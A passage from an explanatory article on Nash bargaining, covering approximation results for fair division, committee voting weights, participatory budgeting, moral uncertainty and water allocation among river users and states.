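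*Easier, but Not Easy* (Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav, 2026) uses the programme over bundles to reach a factor of √2, about 1.414, for such preferences. It also gives fast exact methods for any fixed number of people if everyone ranks the items in the same order, or if each item is worth at least twice the next. These methods go through the items in order of priority and rule out a recipient for an item when giving it to someone else would be better however the remaining items are divided.

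When everyone ranks the items in the same order, another method can get as close as desired to the best product for any number of people, but finding the exact best division is still NP-hard. If people rank the items differently and each item is worth at least twice the next, even guaranteeing 99.96 percent of the best geometric mean is NP-hard.

### Nearly the best product, but not nearly fair

The fairness theorems don't apply to a division whose product is only close to the largest. Suppose two people share ten identical items. Giving one person six and the other four achieves 98 percent of the best geometric mean, but it isn't EF1, because the first person would still have more than the other after losing one item. In a group of 100 people, a division with 98 percent of the best geometric mean could leave one person with only 13 percent of what they would get in the best division.

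In *Improving Nash Social Welfare Approximations*, Garg and McGlaughlin therefore aim for fairness as well as a large product. They express fairness conditions in terms of market prices and round the market's division in a way that preserves those conditions. Their factor is 2, worse than 1.445, but the result is Pareto optimal and satisfies the earlier condition of proportionality up to k goods, with k = 1. The method also guarantees everyone at least 1/(2n) of their maximin share, which is 17 percent for three people, compared with 50 percent under the MNW rule. Its running time doesn't depend on the size of the values, an advantage over Barman and colleagues' price method when values are very large.

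### Exact answers for real inheritances

Hardness results concern the worst cases as problems grow, but families divide few enough items that a computer can usually find the exact best division. Caragiannis and colleagues built a method for Spliddit that uses standard software for problems with yes-or-no variables, with one variable for each pair of a person and an item. This software works well with linear objectives but poorly with logarithms.

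On Spliddit, utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, so the logarithm needs to be exact only at those numbers. Caragiannis and colleagues draw straight lines through its values at 1 and 2, at 3 and 4, and so on up to 999 and 1,000. Because the logarithm curves downward, each line lies above it at all other whole numbers, so the lowest line at any whole number gives the exact logarithm. The programme adds one variable per person, requires it to lie on or below every line, and maximises the sum of these variables.

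On an ordinary quad-core computer, this took less than 30 seconds for 50 people and 150 goods with random values. A more direct version, with a yes-or-no variable for every possible utility level, failed to finish within a minute even for five people and 15 goods. The faster version solved each of the 1,281 Spliddit problems in less than three seconds. One user had to divide about 1,400 items with nine siblings, and the faster version took about 15 seconds on a problem of that size.

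The software works with limited precision, so it could in principle stop at a division slightly below the best. With n people, the two largest products can differ by as little as one part in 1,000ⁿ, so finding the best division exactly takes more digits as the group grows. Guaranteeing EF1 takes much less precision. If a division isn't EF1, moving one item raises the product and changes only two people's utilities. The product of those two utilities is a whole number of at most a million, so it rises by at least one part in a million. A division whose product is within a smaller margin of the largest must therefore be EF1. It must also be Pareto optimal, because an improvement that hurt nobody would raise the product by at least one part in a thousand.

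## Committees, voting rules and public budgets

In Nash's theory an agreement needs everyone's consent, but many committees can settle a matter by vote. Their members often still look for a compromise they all accept, and they bargain knowing who could outvote whom. *Bargaining in committees as an extension of Nash's bargaining theory* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2007) models this by adding a voting rule to the bargaining problem.

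### Bargaining in the shadow of a vote

The voting rule W specifies the winning coalitions, which are the groups of members who can enforce any feasible agreement. If the only winning coalition is the full committee, the model is the same as Nash's. A solution selects an agreement for every combination of a feasible set S, a disagreement point d and a voting rule W.

Nash's axioms of Pareto optimality, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives still apply, with the voting rule held fixed. Anonymity replaces symmetry, so two members must get equal utility only if both the feasible set and the voting rule treat them alike. A new axiom gives members only their disagreement utility if their support never turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

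These axioms lead to a weighted Nash product. As in Kalai's weighted solutions, when members divide one unit of utility, each member's share becomes that member's bargaining weight in every other problem with the same voting rule. The voting rule therefore affects the outcome only through the weights.

Suppose a company has 100 votes, of which Vera has 50, Paul has 49 and Ida has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Vera can win with either of the others, but Paul and Ida can't win without her. Paul's 49 votes do no more for him than Ida's single vote does for her, so anonymity gives them equal weights, but it doesn't determine Vera's weight.

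One more axiom, called transfer, settles this. Suppose a committee changes its rule so that one more coalition can win, and every larger coalition containing it could already win. The axiom requires this change to alter the weights by the same amounts, regardless of which other coalitions can win.

1. If only all three shareholders together could win, each would have a weight of 1/3.

2. If Vera and Paul could also win without Ida, Ida's vote would never matter, and the weights would be 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Letting this pair win adds 1/6 to Vera's weight and to Paul's and takes 1/3 from Ida's.

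3. If Vera and Ida could win without Paul, but Vera and Paul could not win without Ida, the weights would be 1/2 for Vera, 0 for Paul and 1/2 for Ida.

4. Now let Vera and Paul win as well, which gives the company's actual rule. The changes from step 2 raise Vera's weight to 2/3 and Paul's to 1/6, and lower Ida's to 1/6.

These weights are the Shapley–Shubik index. If the members join a coalition one at a time in random order, a member's index is the chance that their arrival turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one. Vera's arrival does so unless she comes first, so her index is 2/3. If she comes first, whoever comes second is decisive, which gives Paul and Ida 1/6 each. As Laruelle and Valenciano recount in *Voting power*, the index goes back to Martin Shubik's suggestion to apply Lloyd Shapley's value for cooperative games to a voting rule, treating the rule as a game where a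 coalition is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

If the three shareholders have 600,000 dollars to divide and value money alike, Vera gets 400,000 and the other two get 100,000 each.

The transfer axiom is harder to defend than the others. Weights could instead be proportional to the number of winning coalitions that would lose without each member, which is three for Vera and one each for Paul and Ida. The resulting weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent satisfy every axiom except transfer. Laruelle and Valenciano (2009), in *Cooperative bargaining foundations of the Shapley-Shubik index*, looked for a firmer basis by allowing random voting rules. Tossing a coin between the rules in steps 2 and 3 gives every coalition the same chance of winning as tossing a coin between the actual rule and unanimity. Suppose only these chances matter, and the weights under a coin toss are the average of the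 weights under the two rules. Then Vera's weight under the actual rule must again be 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3, or 2/3.

Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Noncooperative foundations of bargaining power in committees and the Shapley-Shubik index*, studied several bargaining protocols and obtained the Shapley–Shubik index and other power indices as limit cases. Suppose that in each round a lottery picks a member to propose a division, everyone must accept it, and a refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse. The other members accept a share equal to what they expect from waiting, so the proposer keeps the amount that a refusal would have put at risk. Each member's expected share then equals their chance of proposing. If members join a coalition in random order and the one who makes it a winning coalition gets to propose, these shares match the Shapley–Shubik index. A different way of choosing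 the proposer leads to different weights, so anyone who prefers one index to another has to say which procedure the committee resembles.

### Representatives of large and small groups

Members of a committee often represent groups of different sizes, as in a council of states. For such committees, Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives*, recommend a voting rule that gives each representative bargaining power proportional to the size of their group.

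If everyone in a province has the same interests, Kalai's result about replicated players implies that representatives with weights proportional to their provinces' populations reach the same agreement as all the citizens would by bargaining in person. If three provinces have 4 million, 1 million and 1 million people, the weights should be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which are exactly the weights the shareholders' rule gives. If they have 3 million, 2 million and 1 million people, the weights should be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, but no voting rule for three members has this Shapley–Shubik index.

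For yes-or-no votes, the traditional advice is instead to make a representative's power, measured as the chance of casting the decisive vote, proportional to the square root of the group's size. If a province's n citizens vote independently and each is equally likely to say yes or no, the chance that one citizen's vote decides the province's result is about √(2/(πn)). That is about 1 in 1,250 with a million citizens and 1 in 2,500 with 4 million. To give all citizens the same influence on the final decision, the larger province's representative should therefore have twice, not four times, the power of the smaller province's representative.

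The difference comes from what each argument assumes about people in the same province. If they vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, most of their votes cancel out, and the majority in a large province is usually small compared with its population. Laruelle and Valenciano's advice fits people who share an interest, so there are no opposing interests to cancel out. Even in yes-or-no votes, proportional power comes closer to treating citizens equally when opinions within each province are strongly aligned.

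Both kinds of advice assume that the groups stay in the committee. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* drops this assumption. Weights proportional to what each group has at stake are still the most efficient, but groups with little to gain from cooperating may need extra weight to make cooperation worthwhile. If nobody can enforce the committee's decisions, some groups may even need a veto. Where groups differ only in population, this is a reason to guarantee small ones a minimum representation.

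### When some members can do without the rest

Vera and Paul have reason to object to the division of 400,000, 100,000 and 100,000 dollars, because together they could vote themselves 450,000 and 150,000 and leave Ida with nothing. Laruelle and Valenciano assume that the members look for consensus even though a coalition could impose its will, but their model doesn't explain why the coalition would refrain from doing so.

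In *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, Compte and Jehiel (2010) define the solution as the core allocation with the largest product of payoffs. An allocation is in the core if no subgroup could make all its members better off by acting alone.

Suppose three firms can earn 120 million dollars from a joint project, the first two could earn 90 million without the third, and no other firm or pair could earn anything. The ordinary Nash solution gives each firm 40 million. The first two would then get 80 million together, which is less than they could earn without the third. Among the divisions that give them at least 90 million, the product of the three shares is largest at 45, 45 and 30. If the first two could earn only 70 million by themselves, the equal split would already give them more than that, so each firm would get 40 million.

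The threat works like the outside job in the alternating-offers model, since it matters only if it is better than the proposed deal. Treating 45 million each as the first two firms' disagreement payoffs would instead split the remaining 30 million equally among all three firms, for a division of 55, 55 and 10 million. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) keep this distinction by subtracting what each individual would get in disagreement but treating the threats of larger groups as limits on the possible agreements. They also extend the theory to cases such as cartels, where one group's earnings depend on what other groups do.

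For the shareholders, the core contains only the division that gives Vera everything. If Paul had any money, Vera and Ida could vote to share it between themselves, and Vera and Paul could do the same with any money of Ida's. If the three had equal votes and decided by majority, the core would be empty, because some pair could always vote itself more. Compte and Jehiel's solution would then give no answer, while Laruelle and Valenciano's would give each shareholder 200,000 dollars, but only if the shareholders were willing to forgo a profitable vote.

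*The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* also describes a game that can lead to its solution. In each period, a randomly chosen player makes a proposal, and only one team can form. As the players become more patient, their payoffs approach those in the solution in any efficient equilibrium where their behaviour doesn't depend on past rounds. Such an equilibrium doesn't always exist, even when the core isn't empty.

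### Sharing a public budget

In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget, and everyone gets the same parks and libraries. Nobody can envy another person's bundle, so fairness has to be judged another way. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) uses a version of the core in which a group of residents has a claim to its proportional share of the budget.

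Suppose 60 percent of residents want only project A and 40 percent want only project B, and that each resident's utility is proportional to the money spent on their project. If A gets a fraction x of the budget, the product for 100 residents is

x^60 · (1 − x)^40

which is largest when 60/x = 40/(1 − x), or x = 0.6. Maximising the sum of utilities would give A everything. Maximising the lowest utility would give each project half, and would still do so if 99 percent wanted A.

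Letting each resident direct an equal part of the money is a simpler way to get the 60–40 split, but it can be wasteful. Suppose half of a town's residents live in the north and half in the south, and each half has a pool nearby. Each resident values a dollar spent on the nearby pool at 3, on a central library at 2, and on the other pool at 0. If residents direct their own parts, each pool gets half the money, and a dollar of the budget is worth an average of 1.5 to each resident. The product of the residents' utilities is largest when the library gets everything, which every resident prefers to the even split because each dollar is then worth 2.

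To prove that no subgroup could do better with its own share of the budget, suppose n residents have a budget B. Let x be the spending plan that maximizes the product of their utilities, and suppose everyone has positive utility under x.

1. Suppose a group of s residents could use its share, sB/n, for a plan z that gives each of them more utility than x does.

2. Multiply all the spending in z by n/s. The new plan y costs exactly B, so the whole town could afford it.

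3. Utility is proportional to spending, so each member of the group gets n/s times as much from y as from z. For each of them, the ratio of utility under y to utility under x is therefore above n/s.

4. The s ratios add up to more than s · n/s, which is n. The ratios for the other residents can't be negative, so the total for the whole town is above n.

5. This is impossible, because Kelly's condition for proportional fairness says that these ratios add up to at most n for every feasible plan.

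The proof requires utilities that scale in proportion to the budget. If the utility of A's supporters is the square root of the money spent on A, while B's supporters still value each dollar equally, maximising the product gives A only 43 percent of the budget. A's supporters could do better by spending their own 60 percent share on A. Fain and colleagues found a different convex programme that reaches the core for a wide class of such utilities.

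Fain and colleagues also tested the core on ballots from seven participatory budgeting votes, each with between 200 and 3,000 voters. They assumed that a voter's utility was the number of approved projects that got funded, counting partly funded projects as fractions, and used a separate method to find core allocations for these utilities. After rounding to whole projects, the core allocation was the same in almost every case as funding the projects with the most votes per dollar. In Boston, where more than 2,000 people voted on how to spend a million dollars, both methods chose the same projects. Fain and colleagues suggest that voters' tastes may have been nearly independent. The two methods would have chosen different projects if a large minority had wanted different things from the majority, so the test shows little about how the core would work in a divided city.

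### When the members bring the money

*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) considers people who pay into a common fund and can refuse to join. It raises each person's utility to the power of that person's contribution, then multiplies the results together.

Suppose Nora and Omar each put 100 dollars into a fund for their street. Nora wants only trees. Omar values each dollar spent on trees at 1 and each dollar spent on lighting at 3. Spending all 200 dollars on lighting would maximize the sum of their utilities, but Nora would have done better to buy trees by herself. The product of their utilities is largest when 150 dollars go to trees and 50 to lighting.

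This plan can be described as Nora spending her 100 dollars on trees and Omar spending 50 on trees and 50 on lighting. Omar's split is equal because he gets a utility of 150 from each project. Brandl and colleagues prove that such a breakdown always exists, with each person's money going only to projects they value, in proportion to the utility each project brings them.

The breakdown also gives everyone personal prices. Nora pays two thirds of each dollar spent on trees and Omar pays one third, while Omar pays the full cost of lighting. At these prices, neither could buy a plan they prefer to the actual one with 100 dollars. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium, which is the counterpart for public projects of a market equilibrium with equal budgets for private goods.

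A group can find the plan without a central calculation. If each project starts with 100 dollars, Omar gets a utility of 100 from trees and 300 from lighting. He then divides his own money in the same proportion, 25 dollars for trees and 75 for lighting. With Nora's money, trees now have 125 dollars. After another such step they have about 136, and the amounts approach 150 for trees and 50 for lighting. Such steps always raise the product of the utilities. Brandl and colleagues took the proof of this from research on stock portfolios.

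They also prove that every extra dollar a person contributes raises spending on projects that person finds acceptable by at least a dollar. In the example, each dollar Nora adds raises spending on trees by 1.50 dollars. This gives people a reason to put money they already wanted to spend on such projects into the fund, but not to give more in total.

Residents can still gain by lying about their tastes. If Omar claims not to care about trees, the fund splits equally between trees and lighting, and his true utility rises from 300 to 400 while Nora's falls from 150 to 100. Brandl and colleagues cite a 1980 result by Aanund Hylland that every efficient method except dictatorship sometimes lets people gain by misreporting. Fain and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing the plan at random, giving higher chances to plans that come close to meeting the first-order conditions for the largest product.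 One resident's report then barely changes the chances, and when residents far outnumber projects, the plan is likely to be close to the core.

Brandl and colleagues propose using the rule for an Italian programme that lets taxpayers assign 0.5 percent of their income tax to one organisation. In 2017 more than 10 million people took part and directed more than 300 million euros. Many would presumably have been happy with any of several organisations, so letting them list all of these could leave everyone better off. A similar proposal is meant for donors who want to coordinate their gifts.

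### Projects and decisions that nobody can split

When a city must fund each project fully or not at all, the core can be empty. Suppose six residents share a budget that covers three projects of equal cost. Three live in the north and care only about projects a, b and c. The first ranks them a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. The other three live in the south and have the same pattern of preferences over three other projects. Whatever the city funds, one neighbourhood gets at most one project. If the north gets only a, the second and third residents both prefer c. They are a third of the residents, and a third of the budget would pay for c. The same kind of objection arises whichever project the neighbourhood gets.

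Researchers have therefore weakened the condition, for example by letting a subgroup object only if it could multiply each member's utility by more than a given factor. *A Tight Bound on the Approximate Core for Participatory Budgeting with Three Agents* (2026) studies such an approximation for committees of three, the smallest size at which a majority can outvote a member.

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) studies a group that has to settle several issues at once. Suppose three housemates face six equally important yes-or-no questions, and two of the housemates always agree with each other and disagree with the third. Majority votes would give the pair all six decisions. If the pair gets k of them, the product of the three utilities is k²(6 − k), which is largest when k is 4. The third housemate then gets two decisions, a proportional share.

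With a single question, nobody can give the third housemate a third of it. Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose three weaker standards:

- Proportionality up to one issue requires that each of the n people could reach 1/n of the utility they would have if they decided everything, by changing at most one decision.
- The round robin share is what a person could secure if people took turns deciding issues, this person went last, and the others' decisions brought them nothing.
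- The pessimistic proportional share is what a person would get from deciding 1/n of the issues, rounded down, if those were the issues they cared about least.

The outcome with the largest product of utilities satisfies or approximates all three. The argument for the first is similar to the one for EF1, except that it involves switching a decision instead of moving an item.

### Moral theories as committee members

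A person can also be unsure which moral theory is true, and some philosophers have compared this to a committee. Nick Bostrom and others proposed a "parliament" in which delegates of the theories bargain and vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) make the bargaining precise in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Each theory's bargaining weight is the person's credence in it, or how likely they think it is to be true.

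The best-known alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which averages how good an action is according to each theory, weighted by credence. Unlike the Nash product, this requires a common unit for the theories' values, and many philosophers doubt that one exists. Another alternative is to follow the theory one finds most likely, but then splitting a theory into two slightly different versions can change the decision. Such a split doesn't change the Nash product, since x^0.2 · x^0.3 = x^0.5.

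The disagreement point is the hard part, because moral theories bargain only metaphorically. Two people who fail to agree go their separate ways, but there is no fact about what would happen if talks between theories failed. An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows how much the outcome depends on the choice of disagreement point. Abdullah gives out grants and is unsure whether to count all sentient animals or only humans. The table gives the value of four proposals on each theory's own scale.

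| Proposal | If all sentient animals count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Testing random chemicals on rats | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would choose the rat experiments, because cash is better on both theories. One possible disagreement point uses each theory's lowest value among the other three proposals, which is 10 for the first theory and 0 for the second. With equal credences, eradicating the disease then has the highest product, (15 − 10)(9 − 0) = 45, while cash scores 0. If the rat experiments count too, the first theory's disagreement value drops to −50, and the decision changes to cash, which scores 60 × 10 = 600 against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to leave proposals that nobody would choose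 out when setting the disagreement point.

A third possible starting point is a coin toss that decides which theory gets its favourite proposal, which gives average values of 15 and 5. The Nash product is then highest for a lottery with a 7/9 chance of eradication and a 2/9 chance of leaflets. One could also start from doing nothing, or from what the person would do without any moral concern.

The disagreement point also determines how well the product protects against fanaticism, in which a theory that the person barely believes determines the choice because it assigns enormous stakes to it. Multiplying all of a theory's values by a million does not change which action the product favours. But suppose a theory with 99 percent credence values two actions at 1 and 0, a theory with 1 percent credence values them at 0 and 1, and the disagreement point is −1,000 for the first theory and 0 for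 the second. The product then favours the action preferred by the 1 percent theory, because choosing it reduces the first theory's gain only from 1,001 to 1,000.

It is also difficult to decide which choices to consider together. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction and giving it to help homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories.

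| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the two questions as one decision and measures gains from −10 for both theories, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk. This follows each theory on the question where its stakes are higher. If she takes the questions one at a time, maximizing the product of gains means tossing a coin for each, and the expected value is only 0 instead of 9 on both theories. Considering all of life's choices together would avoid this loss, but nobody can do that in practice.

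Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that maximising the product leads to compromise for the right reason. A donor with 60 percent credence in a theory that favours fighting poverty and 40 percent in one that favours animal welfare may want to split the money 60–40. With each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, this split maximises the product if value is proportional to spending. But a lottery that gives all the money to one cause, with a 60 percent chance of choosing poverty, yields the same product, and most donors who like to split their money would not be equally satisfied with it.

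The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version (2024) calls the comparison an open question.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a disagreement point with a clearer meaning. Each theory is allotted a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it, and if the theories reach no agreement, the person spends each share as its theory recommends. The donor then splits the money 60–40 unless both theories rank another option higher. Suppose one theory favours funding fertility treatment, another favours funding contraception, and both assign some value to malaria nets. With equal credences, the first two programmes would cancel each other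 out, so the theories agree to spend everything on nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that Jenny should consider together everything she can decide now, which includes both of her questions but not the rest of her life.

This proposal is harder to apply to actions that can't be divided. Suppose someone could save two people from a runaway trolley by pushing a third person in front of it, and has 10 percent credence in a theory that requires the push and 90 percent in one that forbids it. One version of the proposal gives each theory a chance in a lottery instead of a share of the resources. The theories have nothing to trade, so there is a 10 percent chance of a push. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The co-authors therefore offer a second version, in which the person takes the action with the highest chance in the lottery. Nobody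 gets pushed, but the theory with 10 percent credence has no influence on the decision.

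## Allocating water among users and states

Countries that share a river have a real disagreement point, unlike moral theories. If their talks fail, each country keeps taking the water it can get, and researchers can try to measure what that outcome is worth to it. Since the 1990s, economists and engineers have built bargaining models for rivers from California to the Mekong.

### Where the bargaining model fits

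A typical water dispute has only a few parties, such as two countries on one river, or the farmers, cities and environmental groups of one valley. They can often gain by cooperating, for example by storing floodwater upstream for use downstream in the dry season, but they seldom have a market that would arrange this. *A Bargaining Model to Simulate Negotiations between Water Users* (Thoyer, Morardet and colleagues, 2001) explains that most water rights let the holder use water but not sell it, and that pricing uses such as recreation or wildlife remains controversial. In the western United States, according to *Property Rights and Water Transfers* (Rausser, Sayre and Simon, 2010), incomplete property rights lead people to negotiate over water instead of trading it. Agreements between countries also have to be voluntary, as *Applications of Negotiation Theory to Water Issues* (Carraro, Marchiori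 and Sgobbi, 2005) notes, which matches Nash's assumption that a deal needs everyone's consent.

Other features of rivers fit Nash's model less well. Water flows one way, so an upstream country can harm a downstream one by taking too much, but the downstream country can't respond in kind. The amount of water changes from year to year. Countries also argue about what is rightfully theirs, and Nash's formula can reflect such claims only through the disagreement point or the weights.

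Some researchers avoid bargaining and build the direction of flow into their axioms. *The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers* (2026) requires that a change in the amount of water entering at one place not affect anyone upstream. One of its rules splits the water that enters the river in each country equally among that country and all those downstream. If 70 units enter in the upper of two countries and 30 in the lower, the upper country gets 35 and the lower one 65. Nash's rule doesn't satisfy this axiom in general, because extra rain downstream can reduce what the lower country would pay for water from upstream.

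### One hundred units

Suppose an upstream farming district and a downstream city share 100 units of water a year, and each unit is worth the same to its user as the last. Without an agreement, the district would use 40 units and the city 20, and the other 40 would run to the sea for lack of a shared reservoir. If the district gets x units, the product of the gains is proportional to

(x − 40)(80 − x)

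which is largest at x = 60. The city gets the other 40. Each side receives its fallback, the amount it would use without an agreement, plus half of the 40 units that the agreement saves. By scale invariance, the result is the same if a unit is worth three times as much to the city as to the district.

| Fallbacks of district and city | Bargaining weights | District's water | City's water |
|---|---|---|---|
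| 40 and 20 | Equal | 60 | 40 |
| 40 and 20 | 2 to 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 50 and 10 | Equal | 70 | 30 |
| 0 and 0 | Equal | 50 | 50 |
| 0 and 0 | 4 to 3 | 57.1 | 42.9 |

The amount of water in the river and the way the users value it are the same in every row. The district's share still ranges from 50 to 70 units, depending on inputs that both sides have a strong incentive to dispute.

The last two rows match rules for dividing a bankrupt firm's assets among creditors, which water researchers often use for comparison. One rule gives each party an equal amount, up to its claim, and the other divides the water in proportion to claims, here 80 units for the district and 60 for the city.

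### Building a model of the Mekong

Houba, Pham Do and Zhu (2011), in *Saving the Mekong River Basin*, built a bargaining model from data in the following steps.

1. Choose the parties. China is upstream. Thailand, Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam, the members of the Mekong River Commission, count as one downstream party.

2. Write down where the water can go. In the wet season, which brings nine tenths of the water, the inflow f in China equals household and industrial use x, plus storage y, plus outflow o:

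   f = x + y + o

Stored water, less evaporation, adds to the supply in the dry season. Whatever water China doesn't use is counted as supply in similar equations for the downstream countries. Dam capacity limits how much each side can store.

3. Turn water into money. Household and industrial use is worth v·log x − c·x, which rises ever more slowly and peaks at x = v/c. Hydropower and irrigation have similar curves, and each side subtracts the costs of dams and floods. Earlier estimates of profits from water, 31 million dollars in China's part of the basin and 1,778 million downstream, determine the relative importance of the uses. The costs of dams, storage, floods and irrigation are assumptions.

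4. Calculate the disagreement point. China chooses the best plan for itself, and the downstream countries make the best of the water that reaches them. These plans are worth 316 million dollars to China and 467 million to the others.

5. Choose the weights. China gets a weight α of either 0.5 or 0.75, the higher figure because it has more political power.

6. Maximise (u₁ − 316)^α · (u₂ − 467)^(1 − α) over all the water plans and payments that the equations allow.

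Without outside aid, China and the downstream countries together gain at most 0.1 million dollars. With 100 million dollars of aid, they gain about 103 million. They split this almost equally if their weights are equal, but China gets about 77 million if its weight is 0.75. In return for its part of the aid, China stores about 40 percent more floodwater, which costs it 14.1 million dollars and benefits the downstream countries by 17.0 million.

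These results are inconsistent. In the model, a dollar is worth the same to both sides and either can pay the other, so the best water plan shouldn't depend on aid. The downstream countries could pay China about 15.6 million dollars for the extra storage, and each side would gain about 1.5 million. Still, the total gain of 2.9 million is less than 0.4 percent of what the two sides have without an agreement, so the conclusion that they have little to gain holds.

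The model's physical quantities are more worrying, because it has China adding 975 cubic kilometres of dam capacity on its own, roughly twice the Mekong's annual flow to the sea. The three dams that China had reportedly completed by 2010 held 40 cubic kilometres. Houba and colleagues acknowledge that China is reluctant to disclose data and that good data on the downstream countries is hard to find.

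The downstream countries' disagreement payoff of 467 million dollars assumes that they manage their part of the river well together. If they don't, which Houba and colleagues consider closer to the present situation, they get only 422.8 million. Better management among themselves is therefore worth 44.2 million dollars to them, about 15 times the joint gain from cooperating with China. In the published version, *Saving a river*, Houba, Pham Do and Zhu (2012) repeated the analysis for 2030 and concluded that the downstream countries have no incentive to negotiate with China and would do better to strengthen the commission.

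### The upstream advantage

Suppose that all 100 units enter the river in the farming district, which can use every one of them. If water is the only thing the two sides can exchange, the district has no reason to let any pass. Payments change this if the city values water more. Say a unit is worth 1 dollar to the district and 3 dollars to the city. The best plan sends all the water to the city, where it is worth 300 dollars. Without an agreement, the district would get 100 dollars of value and the city nothing, so the agreement creates a gain of 200 dollars. With equal weights, the city pays the district 200 dollars, and each side gains 100.

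*Asymmetric Nash Solutions in the River Sharing Problem* (Houba, van der Laan and Zeng, 2014) shows that for rivers with many countries, one can likewise first find the water plan with the largest total benefit and then the payments. It also derives disagreement points from two principles of international water law. Under absolute territorial sovereignty, a country may use all the water on its territory, so the city pays 200 dollars, as before. Under unlimited territorial integrity, a country is entitled to the natural flow from upstream, so the city has a right to all the water and pays nothing. Nash's axioms give no reason to prefer either principle.

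On the Nile, downstream countries such as Egypt and Sudan demand their share of the water, while upstream states such as Tanzania and South Sudan argue that the existing agreements hinder their development. *Fair allocation of riparian water rights* (2024) finds that the division under these agreements is much closer to territorial integrity, which favors downstream states, than to sovereignty, which lets upstream states use the water in their territory.

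Houba, van der Laan and Zeng found that an upstream country with enough bargaining power can prefer a strict version of integrity to sovereignty, although one would expect the opposite. Each country receives its fallback plus its weight times the total gain from cooperation, so a powerful country may do better when poor fallbacks leave more to gain. Suppose cooperation among three countries is worth 120. Under sovereignty, each has a fallback of 30. Under integrity, all the water runs to the last country, which can't use it well, so the fallbacks are 0, 0 and 50. If the first country has a weight of 0.8, it gets 30 + 0.8 × 30 = 54 under sovereignty and 0.8 × 70 = 56 under integrity. With a weight of one third, it gets 40 under sovereignty and 23.3 under integrity, so it prefers sovereignty.

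Carraro and colleagues describe a different compromise, which Stefan Ambec and Yves Sprumont proposed in 2000. Every group of countries should get at least what it could secure by itself, and at most what it would have if nobody else used the river. Both limits are 100 dollars for the farming district, so the city pays 100 dollars instead of 200 and keeps the entire gain. *Sharing a river among satiable countries* (2020) extends this approach to countries that can use only a limited amount of water.

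Any such payment from the city compensates the district for not taking the water. Carraro and colleagues call this the "victim pays" principle and note that it conflicts with the widely accepted view that polluters should pay. Governments also dislike it because paying may earn them a reputation as weak negotiators. Rawls's objection to rewarding threat advantage also applies, at least if the district has no right to all the water. The two sides can sometimes avoid a payment by negotiating over the river together with another issue on which the upstream side wants a concession.

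### Too many claims for the water

When claims add up to more than the river holds, some researchers calculate each party's fallback from the claims. The fallback is what would remain after all the others' claims were met in full, or zero if those claims exceed the supply. If the district claims 80 of 100 units and the city claims 60, the district's fallback is 40 and the city's is 20, as in the first row of the table.

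This rewards exaggeration, although it looks objective. If the district claims 95 units instead of 80, the city's fallback drops to 5. With equal weights, the district's share then rises from 60 units to 67.5, and the city's falls from 40 to 32.5. The same exaggeration would gain the district only 4.1 units under the proportional rule.

A 2016 calculation for the Nile derived fallbacks in this way for Ethiopia, Sudan, Egypt and a group of upstream countries on the White Nile. It used equal weights because the researchers didn't want to assign unequal ones without further study. In the long-term forecast, the countries claim 127 cubic kilometres of water a year and the river supplies 88.2. Under Nash's rule, Ethiopia and the White Nile group get everything they claim, Sudan gets 61 percent and Egypt 63 percent. The proportional rule would give everyone 69 percent. Small claims do well under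 Nash's rule with equal weights because each party receives the same amount above its fallback until its claim is met.

Saleem, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Water Distribution in Dry Regions*, compared the proportional rule with the Nash solution in Iraq's Anbar province, where farms, industry and households depend on the Euphrates. They use a forecast in which supply falls from 2,333 million cubic metres in 2020 to 1,735 million in 2040, while demand rises from 2,727 million to 4,135 million. The proportional rule would meet 86 percent of every sector's demand in 2020 and 42 percent in 2040. In their Nash model, a sector's fallback is the larger of its minimum requirement and whatever would be left after the other sectors' claims were met. The model also allows for bargaining weights.

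The Nash model favours agriculture more than the proportional rule does. Saleem and colleagues judge it slightly more reliable, with an average error of 0.035, against 0.037 for the proportional rule, and a reliability index of 0.073, against 0.076. These differences are tiny, and the measures concern stability rather than fairness, so the choice between the rules depends mainly on whether farms should have priority. Neither rule can do much about a shortage of more than half of demand. *Monotonic Bargaining Solution for Allocating Critically Scarce Transboundary Water* (2017), by other researchers, applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to scarce rivers.

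### Dry years

A division that suits an average year can fail in a drought. Suppose the district and the city share 130 units of water in a wet year and 70 in a dry one, and that without a treaty the district could take 40 and the city 20 in either year. A treaty that gives the city 40 units every year leaves the district with 30 in a dry year, which is less than its fallback. If no court can enforce the treaty, the district will be tempted to break it.

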